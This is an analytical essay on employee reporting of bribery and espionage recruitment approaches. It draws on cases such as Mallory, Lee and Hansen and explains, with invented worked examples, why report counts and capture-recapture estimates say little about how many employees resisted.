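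Embarrassment has had more attention in other fields. *Everybody knows*, a paper on people who witness harassment at work, lists it among the common reasons for not reporting, along with not knowing how or to whom to report, choosing to handle the matter alone, and feeling that nothing can be done. The analogy is loose, because harassment often happens between colleagues and has a victim who may want it to stop. Still, someone who fell for a honeypot or believed a recruiter's praise for their "unique expertise" has an obvious reason to feel embarrassed. An employee who blocks the recruiter and carries on working has also chosen to handle the matter alone, so staff have refused at least some of the approaches that employers never hear about.

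Reporting a fake job offer is also awkward because it can mean admitting to a job search. The PERSEREC studies don't appear to have examined this problem. It is more common when recruiters advertise, because nearly everyone who replies is looking for work. Some of these people might rather tell the FBI or MI5 than their own manager.

One finding suggests that staff may report approaches more reliably than other matters. Managers told Wood and Marshall-Mies that self-reports were the most common, supervisors' reports about subordinates were much less common, and coworkers' reports were the least common. A contact report is a kind of self-report, since it describes something that happened to the person who makes it. However, people may disclose their own debts or arrests because they expect an investigator to find out anyway. They have no such reason to mention a bribe they turned down in private.

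### What gets people to report more

There is plenty of advice on how to raise reporting, but little evidence that any of it works. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended that security managers keep a reporter's identity confidential if asked, acknowledge every report and, where appropriate, tell the reporter what came of it. These recommendations address their participants' fears, but the study didn't test whether they increased reporting. MIT Sloan, the business school, summarises similar advice from Rowe, who writes that bystanders are more likely to act if they expect it to make a difference and believe that the organisation will respond quickly.

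Nelson and colleagues reached much the same conclusions from the research literature and interviews with experts. According to PERSEREC (2019), they favoured a reporting system that is clear, trusted and easy to use. The experts also asked for clearer policy, training built around realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Scenarios seem particularly suitable for recruitment approaches, because the hard part is often noticing when an ordinary consulting job has become a recruitment attempt.

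Some of those experts also thought the department did too little to hold people accountable for reporting. Penalties for not reporting might persuade someone who is hesitating on the first day, but they could deter an employee who has already waited three months, because a late report would also reveal a punishable delay. An employer that wants to hear about slow, friendly recruitment would do better to make clear that it much prefers a late report to none.

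Proposals also differ on how much employees should have to report. Wood and Marshall-Mies wanted a short list of serious behaviours, with examples, and predicted that people would report more of the things that mattered if the rules left out private troubles. A 2014 White House review instead called for the government to "clarify and expand" its requirements, and Directive 3 followed three years later. For recruitment approaches, the case for a short list is stronger, because an employee who remembers a single instruction, such as to report anyone who offers money for inside information, is more likely to follow it than one who has to search a list that includes foreign bank accounts and roommates.

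In the 2019 study, security files had a matching report for 35% of discharges for drugs but only 9% of positive drug tests. Dickerhoof and colleagues suggest that commanders may wait for a broader pattern of bad conduct before they report, or may report when it helps support a discharge already under way. If the second explanation is right, people report more when reporting benefits them. But the discharge cases were probably more serious, so the gap doesn't measure how much difference the incentive made.

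Data from the contractors allow a rough before-and-after comparison. FedScoop describes how DSS built closer relationships with many of the biggest defence companies to improve their reporting. The number of possible collectors that DSS identified rose 38%, from 717 in fiscal 2013 to 989 in fiscal 2014. More staff can't account for most of this rise, because the DSS counterintelligence directorate grew only from 134 people to 143, according to the Department of Defense. Its budget fell. Better cooperation may well have helped, but more foreign activity would also have raised the number, and the figure doesn't show whether employees reported a larger share of the approaches they received.

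Aviation has gone further than most industries in protecting people who report. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers and removes their names, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A security office could copy only part of this. It has to know who made a contact report, because counterintelligence officers will want to question that person about the recruiter, and it can't promise to forgive someone who sold secrets. But it could promise not to punish staff for looking for another job, or for talking to a recruiter before they understood what he wanted.

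Rewards might work faster but are harder to control. A bonus for every report would probably bring in a lot of junk mail, and a bonus only for serious cases would reward people for waiting until the recruiter made an unmistakable offer. China's security ministry chose not to prosecute Zhang, partly because he had come forward. An employer that treats such people leniently should hear from more of them, but its files would then contain more employees who went along with a recruiter for a while. Its staff could therefore appear easier to recruit just when the employer had become better at finding out what happened to them.

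## Does reporting an approach show that the employee resisted it?

People sometimes report a recruitment approach and accept it anyway. Between June 2018 and May 2019, the US government won espionage convictions against Kevin Mallory, Jerry Chun Shing Lee and Ron Hansen, three former intelligence officers who had dealt with Chinese intelligence. All three had told the CIA or the FBI something about their Chinese contacts before they were charged.

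US contractors send more than 30,000 SCRs a year, and there is no sign that many come from people working for the other side. But anyone who treats a report as evidence of resistance needs a way to tell an honest report from one like Mallory's.

### What Mallory disclosed and what he hid

Mallory had been a covert CIA case officer (someone who recruits and runs spies) and had also worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). By early 2017 he was a self-employed consultant, $230,000 in debt and behind on his mortgage, according to Giglio's *China's Spies Are on the Offensive*. A Chinese recruiter who shared five connections with him wrote to him on LinkedIn and introduced him to "Michael Yang", who claimed to work for a think tank in Shanghai.

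Most of what we know about the next three months comes from Green (2017), *Criminal Complaint*, the sworn statement of an FBI agent who interviewed Mallory. Mallory visited Yang in Shanghai in March and again in April. After the first trip, he wrote to at least two former CIA colleagues to ask for contacts in the agency's East Asia section. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-CIA Contractor Found Guilty of Giving Secrets to China*, he told one of them that he was "getting banged on" by men who behaved like undercover officers. Both colleagues brushed him off. They later told the jury that his request had seemed suspicious and that they had promptly reported it to their superiors.

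On 21 April customs officers in Chicago searched Mallory on his way home from the second trip and found $16,500 he had not declared. He told them he had been on holiday with his son and had advised an acquaintance from church about preventing bullying. He then asked a former colleague again for help arranging a meeting, and this time he got one, for 12 May.

Before that meeting, he sent Yang classified documents on a phone Yang had given him for secret messages. On 3 May he explained that he had blacked out the classification markings on one of them, and asked Yang to split the payment into four parts. Two days later he wrote that "your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid for."

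On 12 May Mallory told the CIA that he now believed the men in Shanghai were Chinese intelligence officers, and that they had given him the phone. On 24 May he told the FBI about the LinkedIn contact, the two trips and $25,000 in cash payments. He said he had written two short unclassified papers for the men, who wanted him to find a job in the US government. He also let the agents copy the phone. But he denied several times that he had given the men any other documents.

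Messages on the phone proved he was lying. Mallory believed the phone deleted its message history, but some of his messages to Yang appeared on the screen while he was showing the agents how it worked. In one, he offered to bring "the remainder of the documents" in June. He said he was just stringing Yang along. About nine days later, FBI technicians recovered the messages from early May.

Mallory had sent at least two classified documents and prepared at least three more to send, according to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*. One of them contained details that could identify people who had secretly helped the United States. The jury convicted him on all counts. The judge set aside two because the court was the wrong venue for them, and sentenced him to 20 years on the rest. In 2022 an appeals court rejected his complaint about how the trial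 had handled secret evidence, according to Dixon (2022) in *Case Summaries*.

### Was the report a trick from the start?

Prosecutors argued that Mallory had "selectively disclosed his contacts" so that he would have a defence if he was caught (Axios, *Ex-CIA officer found guilty of espionage*, 2018). The judge similarly said at a bail hearing that he thought Mallory had gone to the FBI to get a step ahead of it, Courthouse News reported.

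Mallory's lawyers said that he was using his training to find out whether the men were spies, and that the documents he sent were worthless. They argued that if he had wanted money, he would have sold the far better secrets he knew. FindLaw's *United States of America v. Kevin Patrick Mallory* reproduces a pretrial order in which the same judge allowed evidence of his attempts to contact the CIA, because the attempts suggested that he didn't intend to harm the United States. The court treated the reports as some evidence of innocence, which the jury could weigh against the phone. An employer could sensibly weigh a contact report against other evidence in the same way.

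Mallory may also have been sincere when he first tried to report the approach in March, and changed his mind by May. The public record doesn't settle this. He had received $10,000 in March, but there is no evidence that he had sent any secrets by then. If he was sincere, his attempt to report was still no guide to what he would do six weeks later.

The FBI was also lucky that the messaging app kept a log it should not have kept. A government engineer told the jury that the app may have crashed. If it had worked as Mallory expected, the agents would have seen a man who came forward voluntarily, described his recruiters, admitted taking their money and handed over their phone, and few honest reports contain that much. Customs officers and Mallory's former colleagues had given the authorities reasons to distrust him, but neither the cash nor the odd messages showed that he had sold secrets.

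### Lee and Hansen

Lee left the CIA in 2007 and lived in Hong Kong. On 26 April 2010, two Chinese intelligence officers met him across the border in Shenzhen. They offered him $100,000 in cash for his cooperation and said they would take care of him for life. On 11 May he told a CIA officer about the approach but mentioned neither offer, according to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018). Security Boulevard's *China’s CIA Penetration, Jerry Lee, Pleads Guilty* (2019), by a former CIA officer, adds that the meeting was a private dinner, which Lee passed off as a contact at a conference.

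Three days after Lee's report, about $17,500 in cash went into his bank account, the first of many such deposits. By the end of May he had typed up secret information about where the CIA posted its officers, in response to written requests from the Chinese.

Lee pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to 19 years. According to the Associated Press, prosecutors said Chinese intelligence had paid him more than $840,000, while his lawyers said the government had never proved that the money came from China or that he had handed over any secrets. This dispute matters less here, because his report was misleading whether or not he later handed anything over.

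The timing of Lee's report looks quite good. He made it 15 days after the offer, before any payment or document that investigators know of. The only problem was that he left things out, including the $100,000, which the CIA officer who heard the report may have had no way to know about.

Hansen, a former DIA officer, was more open about money. Chinese agents began recruiting him in early 2014, and the FBI began investigating him that year. In 2015, unaware of the investigation, he met FBI agents nine times. He told them that two Chinese operatives had offered him $300,000 a year for "consulting services" and had paid him by buying computer products from him at inflated prices, according to WRAL's *U.S. Army Veteran Tried to Spy for China, Officials Say*. He also repeatedly offered to work as a double agent against China. The FBI told him to report any further contact from the Chinese, but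 he kept meeting them in China without telling the FBI, according to Axios' *Former intelligence officer charged with attempting to spy for China* (2018).

From 2016 Hansen pressed a serving DIA case officer to supply secrets for him to sell. The officer reported him and became an FBI source, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Defense Intelligence Officer Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage*. In June 2018, as part of the FBI's operation, the officer gave Hansen the classified documents he had requested. The officer's report is much better evidence of resistance than anything Hansen said in his nine meetings, because the FBI could see how the officer behaved afterwards.

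Mallory, Lee and Hansen had all left their agencies, and all three had trained as case officers, so they knew how to tell a cover story. Most engineers would probably be worse at that, but they wouldn't need training to report a strange dinner without mentioning the money.

### Recruits who said nothing

Candace Claiborne, an office manager at the State Department, was required to report contacts with suspected foreign intelligence officers but never did. Two Chinese agents gave her and her family tens of thousands of dollars in cash and benefits over five years, including holidays, a furnished apartment and fashion school tuition. In return she gave them internal documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Former State Department Employee Sentenced for Conspiring with Chinese Agents*. She misled investigators who asked about the two men. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud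 the United States and was sentenced to 40 months in prison.

Claiborne knew what the agents were, since she told an accomplice that they were "spies". She had also been trained on the need for openness, according to the prosecutor quoted in the Department of Justice's *State Department Employee Arrested and Charged With Concealing Extensive Contacts*. Poor awareness, which official campaigns usually try to correct, therefore can't explain her silence.

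In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customer data. Coinbase told the US securities regulator that its own monitoring had detected staff opening records without a business need, and that it had dismissed them before the criminals demanded a ransom. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, dismissed an employee in 2025 for sharing pictures of his screen, which hackers posted online. It said an internal investigation had identified him.

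According to both companies, neither learned of the betrayal from the person who had accepted the offer. Contact reports from other staff might have alerted Coinbase to the bribery earlier. But even many reports from agents who had refused would not have shown that their colleagues had refused too.

### Telling a good report from a bad one

How much a report shows about resistance depends on how soon the employee made it, what it left out, whether money or information had already changed hands, and whether other evidence supports it. The table applies these factors to Mallory, Lee and Hansen. It also covers the Tesla employee who reported a $500,000 bribe offer and Zhang, the Chinese defence researcher, both discussed in earlier sections.

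| Who reported | How soon? | What did the report leave out? | Had money or information already changed hands? | What did other evidence show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla employee | Within four days of the offer | Nothing known | No | Messages and recordings supported him |
| Zhang | After the contact had ended | Not known | Yes, both gifts and information | Only the Chinese ministry's account is public |
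| Lee | 15 days after the offer | The $100,000 and the promise of lifelong support | Not as far as investigators know | His own notes and files incriminated him |
| Mallory | About three months after first contact | The classified documents | Yes, both | His phone contradicted him |
| Hansen | A year or more after recruitment began | Later meetings in China | Yes, at least money | A colleague's report exposed him |

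A quick report is some evidence of resistance because it leaves the employee less time to make a deal. But security offices should measure the delay from when the employee realised what was happening, which may be long after the first message. Otherwise, an honest employee fooled for months by a cover company would look worse than Lee.

An employee who reports before taking any money has given up a chance to profit, while one who reports afterwards may not have. But Lee's case shows that a person can report early and still keep the offer open. A security officer can make this harder by asking directly what the outsider offered and whether the employee has accepted or handed over anything. The questions won't stop a determined liar, but an employee with something to hide would have to lie rather than just leave it out, and a lie is easier to act on if evidence turns up later. One of the charges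 against Mallory was for giving false answers to the FBI.

Confirmation matters most, because without it the security office must take the employee's word on the other three points. Someone hiding a payment can also lie about when the contact began. Travel records and the outsider's original messages can help confirm the employee's account, but the best evidence is a conversation that investigators can watch. An employee's willingness to hand over evidence is a weaker sign of honesty than it seems, since Mallory volunteered his phone believing it was empty.

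Few reports will pass all of these tests. When someone reports a single message from a stranger and then blocks the sender, there may be little to confirm.

### Refusing a bribe and resisting other pressure

A confirmed refusal shows how one person responded to one offer at one time. Someone who turned down $500,000 to plant malware would probably have turned down $50,000 for the same job. Their response to other kinds of pressure is much harder to infer.

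Financial trouble can make the same offer worth more to someone. Mallory owed $230,000, and Hansen had no known income except a pension of $1,900 a month when he allegedly began working for the Chinese. Lee had lost his job at a tobacco company in 2009, and his next business failed. Financial trouble alone doesn't explain what these men did, since many people in worse trouble never sell a secret. But an employee who refused a bribe in a good year and reported it might think differently after a divorce or a bad investment, even though the old report would still be on file.

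Threats differ from bribes because they make refusal dangerous. The Tesla employee could say no to Kriuchkov and be no poorer than before. An employee whose relatives are held by a hostile state may endanger them by refusing, and may endanger them further by telling anyone.

An employee who thinks their company is dangerously secretive might be insulted by an offer of cash, yet give the same files for free to someone who claims to want transparency, which is one of the approaches RAND describes. Refusing the bribe would then be a sign of principle but not of loyalty to the employer.

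A recruiter who cultivates an employee slowly may never make a clear offer that the employee can refuse. One of the two agents in Claiborne's case had known her since at least 2007, according to an FBI affidavit published by the Department of Justice, and some of the benefits went to a close relative studying in Shanghai. By the time someone asks for a document, refusing may mean giving up a friendship and a relative's school fees. A recruiter who works this way avoids the resistance people show when a stranger offers them money.

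### What a partial or late report is still good for

Security officers have good reason to want reports even when they don't show that the employee resisted. Mallory's report gave the FBI the evidence that convicted him. A forensic analyst told the jury that it was "rare" for a custom phone from Chinese spies to end up in American hands. Mallory's former colleagues had already raised the alarm, but without his report the FBI might not have seen the messages.

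Lee's report also helped, though more slowly. Because the CIA knew that Chinese officers had approached him, it could ask him in 2012 what they had wanted. He hid their written requests, then admitted receiving them when he spoke to the FBI in May 2013, according to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*. He was not convicted until 2019, so a partial report does not guarantee quick action.

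An honest report can also protect colleagues who would have said yes. If the first engineer a recruiter contacts tells the security office, the office can warn everyone else and look for other messages from the same account. The company is then safer, even though its staff are no harder to bribe than before.

### Do reports deter recruiters?

Advocates of contact reporting can also argue that recruiters will avoid a workplace where people tend to report them. A recruiter can't easily tell a willing recruit from one who is working with the FBI. Kriuchkov spent two weeks negotiating with an employee who had already reported him, and Hansen took documents from an officer who had already reported him too. Even a recruit who delivers genuine secrets may be a double agent. In an affidavit, FBI agent Fokas described a double agent whom the US government had run against Chinese intelligence since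 March 2015, and who had met its officers and given them classified information.

No published study appears to measure whether more reporting leads to fewer approaches. Some of the recruiters' habits suggest they worry about exposure. Kriuchkov put the phones out of reach before making his offer. His group was also reluctant to pay in advance, though it may just have feared that the employee would take the money and do nothing. Green writes that Chinese intelligence prefers to meet its sources inside China and will pay for their travel. Meeting there makes arrest much less likely, though it may have other advantages too.

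These precautions are evidence that recruiters adapt, but only weak evidence that they give up. Online recruitment has made adapting easier. *Covert Connections*, an article about LinkedIn by Lisenbee, a US Air Force officer, calls the method "low-risk, low-cost". If an employee reports a false profile run from another country, the recruiter may only have to make a new one.

Events since Mallory's conviction also count against strong deterrence. The courts gave him, Lee and Hansen long sentences, and in September 2020 the FBI and NCSC released a short film based on Mallory's case, as The American Bazaar recounts. Fake consultancies kept appearing, including the 13 whose domains the FBI seized in June 2026. There might have been more without the prosecutions. But in these cases the recruits went to prison, and the Justice Department's announcements mention no arrest of the Chinese officers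 who recruited them.

Reporting may do more to deter staff. Claiborne had to trust an accomplice to keep quiet, and Hansen went to prison because he misjudged a colleague. An employee who expects colleagues to report an approach has a practical reason to refuse, or at least to avoid involving anyone else. Sending recruiters elsewhere may also be enough for an individual company. A criminal gang that wants any large firm's money can choose one where staff are less likely to report an approach. An intelligence service that wants one company's secrets has to keep trying there, perhaps by looking for the employee who has most to lose by reporting.

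## What can be inferred from the number of reports?

Few employers can investigate a report as thoroughly as the FBI investigated Mallory's. Most have only a total, such as 12 reported approaches in a year. The same total could come from a workforce that turned every recruiter down or from one in which a dozen people accepted. To tell these two cases apart, an employer needs to find out about some approaches independently of its staff.

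### The arithmetic behind a total

If we ignore partial reports and unfounded ones, an employee reports an approach only after recognising it and refusing it. The number of reports is then:

R = A × v × u × s

- R is the number of reports.
- A is the number of approaches that outsiders made.
- v is the share of those approaches that employees recognised.
- u is the share of recognised approaches that employees refused.
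- s is the share of those refusals that employees reported.

The reporting rate, R ÷ A, equals v × u × s, where u is resistance to recognised approaches. The employer can't calculate u from R alone because A, v and s are also unknown.

The table shows two invented companies with 12 reports each. At the first, v is 0.8, u is 1 and s is 0.75. At the second, v is 0.3, u is 0.8 and s is 0.25.

| Invented example | First company | Second company |
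|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 20 | 200 |
| Recognised | 16 | 60 |
| Recognised and refused | 16 | 48 |
| Reported | 12 | 12 |
| Silent refusals of recognised approaches | 4 | 36 |
| Knowingly recruited | 0 | 12 |
| Never recognised | 4 | 140 |

The second company has 12 employees who knowingly work for an outsider. It also had 140 approaches that nobody recognised, and some may have led an employee to sell information to what looked like a consultancy. Its reporting rate is 6%, compared with 60% at the first company, but the two security offices have the same number of reports.

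Twelve honest reports of separate approaches mean that outsiders made at least 12 approaches and that staff refused at least 12. If the employer also knew A, the reporting rate would be a minimum for the share of approaches that staff recognised and refused. The first company could then say that this share was at least 60%, and the second that it was at least 6%, though the second company's real figure is 24%.

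Even a serious loss of resistance would barely change the number of reports. Suppose staff at the first company go from refusing every approach they recognise to accepting one in ten. The expected number of reports falls from 12 to 10.8. A count of this size often varies by three or four from year to year by chance alone, so nobody would notice the drop.

### Why more reports don't solve the problem

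More data usually makes an estimate more accurate, but it doesn't help much when the people with the worst answers stay silent. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) discusses a measure of this problem, the effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would be as accurate, on average, as a larger set of volunteered data.

Suppose that staff refuse 90% of approaches and that only those who refuse report them. Every report then describes a refusal, so an employer who estimated the refusal rate from reports would get 100%, which is ten percentage points too high. An estimate from a random sample of nine approaches would typically be off by the same amount, since √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 9) = 0.1. Even 4,000 reports would therefore give no better an estimate of the refusal rate than nine approaches chosen at random.

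Drug side effects present a similar difficulty, since doctors and patients report them voluntarily once a drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies not to use the rate of these reports to classify how common a side effect is.

### What zero reports can mean

An employer may receive no reports because nobody approached its staff, nobody recognised the approaches, everybody accepted, or those who refused said nothing. It may also receive none by chance. For example, if a company's staff are approached ten times in a year and each approach has a 10% chance of being reported, the company has a 35% chance of receiving no reports that year (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

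Basiri and Brunsdon give the example of burglary figures based on insurance claims. Households without insurance make no claims, so they appear in the data as never burgled. Since many of them also can't afford an alarm, the figures contain a "phantom" set of unprotected homes with no burglaries, and a researcher would underestimate how much alarms help. An employer could make the same mistake about training. If the departments that skip security briefings also report nothing, the briefings may appear to increase the number of recruitment approaches.

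Statisticians can allow for extra zeros with a model in which some units always record zero and the counts for the rest vary by chance. In the version Basiri and Brunsdon describe, the probability of a zero is π + (1 − π)e^−λ, where π is the share of units that always record zero and λ is the average count among the rest. For the US contractors, such a model would put most facilities in the always-zero group, but we couldn't tell from it why they always record zero.

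Zero reports are more informative if staff were asked about approaches and answered. Basiri and Brunsdon point out that if 99% of a population say they have not been burgled, burglary is probably rare, provided they are telling the truth, whereas the same answer from 10% is much weaker evidence. An employer could ask all staff every quarter whether anyone has approached them, and record each "no". That would at least separate employees who noticed nothing from those who never thought about it, though anyone who had accepted an offer would presumably also answer "no".

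### What a rise can mean

Suppose reports at the second invented company double from 12 to 24. If this is because there were twice as many approaches, the formula implies that the number of knowing recruits also doubled, to 24. If instead employees have become twice as willing to report their refusals, so that s rises from 0.25 to 0.5, there are still 12 knowing recruits. Better training could also double the number of reports, by raising v from 0.3 to 0.6. The company might then be safer, because some employees who would have unknowingly helped a fake consultancy now refuse.

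The security office can also change the total by changing what it counts. It might start counting every unsolicited message from a headhunter, or stop checking whether a report describes a real attempt. Definitions make a large difference even in official figures, as DCSA's counts of "likely", "serious" and "credible" reports show.

An employer can rule out some of these explanations with good records. It can keep its definition fixed, or recount old reports whenever the definition changes, and note the dates of training and reporting campaigns. A jump in reports in the week after a briefing probably reflects the briefing. But to distinguish a rise in approaches from a rise in reporting, the employer needs a measure of approaches that doesn't depend on staff reports.

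### Where to find approaches that staff didn't report

Such a measure can be a partial list of approaches, as long as whether an approach is on the list doesn't depend on whether staff reported it.

| Independent list | What it can include | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications from an agency such as MI5 or the FBI | Staff named in a recruiter's records or messages | Recruiters whom the agency hasn't found |
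| Takedowns by a networking site | Staff whom a removed profile contacted, if the site will name them | Recruiters who use other channels |
| Searches of company mail | Approaches sent to work addresses | Private accounts, phone calls and meetings |
| Decoy profiles | Approaches to invented employees | How real employees respond |

Company mail is the easiest of these for an employer to search, but it contains only some of the approaches. Email was the most common channel in DCSA's analysis of attempts against US contractors, yet it featured in only 32% of incidents. A mail search may also find only the opening message if the conversation then moved to an encrypted app.

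A single campaign can be more informative than a year's total. In another invented example, a fake recruiter sends the same message to 15 engineers at their work addresses, and six of them report it. The employer then knows that 40% of them reported the message, and it can also find out what the other nine did.

### Decoy profiles

A decoy is an online profile of an employee who doesn't exist. In its first report on fake recruiters, FDD urged the US government to create such "sock puppet" profiles and make them attractive to foreign agents, according to ASIS International's *DOGE Danger*.

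Paradise, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Creation and Management of Social Network Honeypots for Detecting Targeted Cyber Attacks*, tested decoy profiles with a large European company. They ran profiles for seven invented employees on LinkedIn and Xing, a rival professional network, over eight months. They accepted every incoming contact request and investigated the unfamiliar senders, eight of whom they judged suspicious. Three of the eight claimed to want a job and sent CVs, one of which contained code that doesn't belong in a CV. The decoys' mailboxes also received 21 suspicious emails, five of which reached one decoy's address before its profile was online.

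None of this was clearly a recruitment approach, and some of it was ordinary spam or fraud. The trial shows that decoys can attract hostile attention, but not that they would fool a patient recruiter who checks a target's history. Paradise and colleagues were mainly testing how to run the profiles. They note that skilled attackers build trust slowly, and think a longer study would have found more.

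The trial also suggests that decoys should have no contact with real staff. To make the profiles look credible, the researchers sent contact requests to real employees, and on average 70% accepted. But one employee couldn't find the supposed colleague in the company address book and asked the human resources department. This led to an internal investigation, and five months into the trial the company told the researchers to stop contacting staff. The employee had done what security training recommends, but a count of suspicious contacts would have included the company's own experiment. Paradise and colleagues suggest adding decoys to the address book. This would make them more convincing, but it would also defeat the employee's check, which the same paper recommends as a defence.

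Decoys that only receive messages can give a rough figure for A. Suppose ten decoys resembling a company's engineers receive five approaches in a year, or one for every two profiles. If real engineers attract the same interest, 200 of them would receive about 100 approaches. If they file 40 reports, their reporting rate is about 40%.

In practice, ten decoys are far too few to estimate the reporting rate. Chance could easily have raised or lowered the count of five approaches, and the 95% range for the underlying average runs from about 1.6 to 11.7. That gives between 32 and 233 approaches to the real engineers, and therefore a reporting rate anywhere from 17% to over 100%, which is impossible. A government could run many more decoys than a company could, and tell employers which recruiters had approached the decoys.

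### Estimating the total from two lists

An organisation can compare its staff reports, name by name, with an independent list of approaches to real employees. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from the study of wildlife. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

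For two lists, *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the formula:

N = N_A × N_B ÷ N_AB

N is the estimated total, N_A and N_B are the numbers on each list, and N_AB is the number on both. Suppose that staff at a company report 40 approaches, that the security office knows of 25 from independent sources, and that 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100 approaches, and the reporting rate is 40%. The two lists together contain 55 different approaches, so the employer doesn't know about the other 45 or so.

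Researchers have used the method to check how complete many kinds of records are. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* includes one study estimating that French hospital records contained 37% of cases of a hantavirus disease, and another estimating that they contained 73% of invasive meningococcal infections. In computer security, *Fishing for phishes* (2007) compared two lists of phishing sites over 80 days and estimated that they had captured about 40% of the scams.

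The same phishing lists captured about 80% of the blocks of internet addresses that the scammers used, so the result depends heavily on the unit counted. An employer that counts recruiters will probably get a higher figure than one that counts approaches, for the same reason that Taiwan's 87% could be so high.

The estimate of 100 is also less precise than it looks. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the formula that corrects a bias in small samples, along with its margin of error. With the same invented numbers, this version gives a total of about 96, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 132. The reporting rate could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 66%, before allowing for any faults in the lists.

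### What the two-list estimate assumes

The paper on homeless deaths sets out four conditions, and recruitment approaches could violate all of them.

The researcher has to match the lists correctly, which is difficult when a recruiter uses several names, as "William Harrison" did when he moved to WhatsApp. If the security office misses two of the ten matches in the invented example, the estimated total rises from 100 to 125.

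The population must also be closed, meaning that nobody enters or leaves it during the count. An employer can come close to this by comparing approaches to the same staff over the same period.

The estimate assumes that every approach has the same chance of getting on to a list. This is unlikely, because staff and agencies both spot crude approaches more easily than subtle ones. Suppose that outsiders made 260 approaches, 60 of them crude and 200 subtle. Staff report half of the crude ones and one in 20 of the subtle ones, or 30 + 10 = 40. The independent sources find a third of the crude ones and one in 40 of the subtle ones, or 20 + 5 = 25. About 10 approaches would be on both lists, nearly all of them crude. The employer would see the same 40, 25 and 10 as before and estimate 100 approaches, although there were 260 and staff reported only 15% of them.

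Finally, the lists must be independent, so that an approach on one is no more or less likely to be on the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian records, describes how this can fail. The doctor who examines a body may hear from the police and the labour inspectorate that the death happened at work and record it as work-related, which makes a death on one register more likely to be on another. This kind of dependence makes the estimated total too low. If being on one list makes an approach less likely to be on the other, the estimate is too high. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) finds that the first error is common in public health and demography.

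Security offices can easily create the same problem. An employee's report of a message may prompt a search of company mail, which then finds the same message. Or an agency may warn people that a recruiter has targeted them, and they then file reports. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured" and compare them to fish set aside from the first catch and counted again in the second. Fish counted this way give no information about how many are in the lake.

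In the invented example, suppose the security office tells all 25 people on the independent list that they were targets, and eight who hadn't reported the approach now do so. Staff reports rise to 48 and matches to 18. The estimated total falls from 100 to 67, and the apparent reporting rate rises from 40% to 72%, though staff are no more likely to report an approach unprompted. The employer can avoid this error by recording dates and excluding any report made after a warning and any message found because of a report.

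### How much could dependence matter?

When researchers suspect that their lists are dependent, they can give a range of estimates instead of one. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops a formal method for this and applies it to three lists of people who inject drugs in Brussels, which may be dependent.

A simpler version is to recalculate for several plausible strengths of dependence. Dependence is usually measured by an odds ratio, which here is the odds that a reported approach is on the independent list divided by the same odds for an unreported approach. A ratio of 1 means no dependence. In the invented example, the number of approaches on neither list is 45 times this ratio.

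| Assumed odds ratio | Estimated approaches | Implied reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78 | 52% |
| 1 (independent) | 100 | 40% |
| 2 | 145 | 28% |
| 4 | 235 | 17% |

Every row fits the 40, 25 and 10 equally well, so the lists alone can't show which row is right. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield argue in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) that every estimate of this type depends on an untestable assumption about the cases nobody saw. Researchers who can't justify such an assumption should not produce an estimate.

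A third list helps to detect some kinds of dependence but doesn't remove the problem. Jones and colleagues studied 192,551 people in England who appeared on at least one of three lists of problem drug users, drawn from treatment, arrests and probation. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have led to the highest figure, which experts consider infeasible.

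An employer could reasonably publish a more modest claim than an estimate of the total number of approaches, such as "Staff had already reported 10 of the 25 approaches we learned about from other sources." This claim requires no statistical model, and readers can judge for themselves whether those 25 approaches resemble the rest.

### Asking a random sample of staff

The most reliable way to make one list independent of another is to choose it at random. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) proposes this for infectious diseases. People who volunteer for a test often think they are at high risk, so they don't represent the whole community. The researchers therefore draw a small random sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that it can't affect who volunteers. Doerfler and colleagues apply a similar design to breast cancer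 recurrence around Atlanta, where staff reviewed the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients.

An employer could choose a tenth of its staff at random at the end of the year and ask them in private about any approaches they had received. Suppose staff had already reported 40 approaches and the employer learns of six more in the interviews. Because the sample is a tenth of the workforce, the employer would estimate that about 60 approaches went unreported, making the estimated total 40 + 6 ÷ 0.1 = 100. A formula from Doerfler and colleagues gives a 95% range of roughly 54 to 146.

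The method assumes that the random check classifies every case correctly. A review of medical records may come close to that, but an interview about bribery does not. Employees who refused an approach and forgot to report it will probably say so when asked, particularly if the employer promises not to punish them for reporting late. Those who accepted will probably lie, and those who never recognised the approach can't report it. The interviews would therefore estimate silent refusals well but find few recruits.

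### Why recruits are missing from both lists

People who accept an offer have an obvious reason not to report it. They are also less likely to appear on an independent list of people approached, because both they and the recruiter want to hide the contact. If they delete the first message, talk on a private phone or meet abroad, a search of the company's mail may find nothing. A failed approach may leave an unanswered message in the employee's inbox for years.

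If hidden recruits have almost no chance of appearing on either list, the two-list method leaves them out. In the invented example, the estimate would be 100 whether the company had no hidden recruits or 50. The figure is best read as an estimate of the approaches that staff or the independent sources had some real chance of revealing, most of which probably failed.

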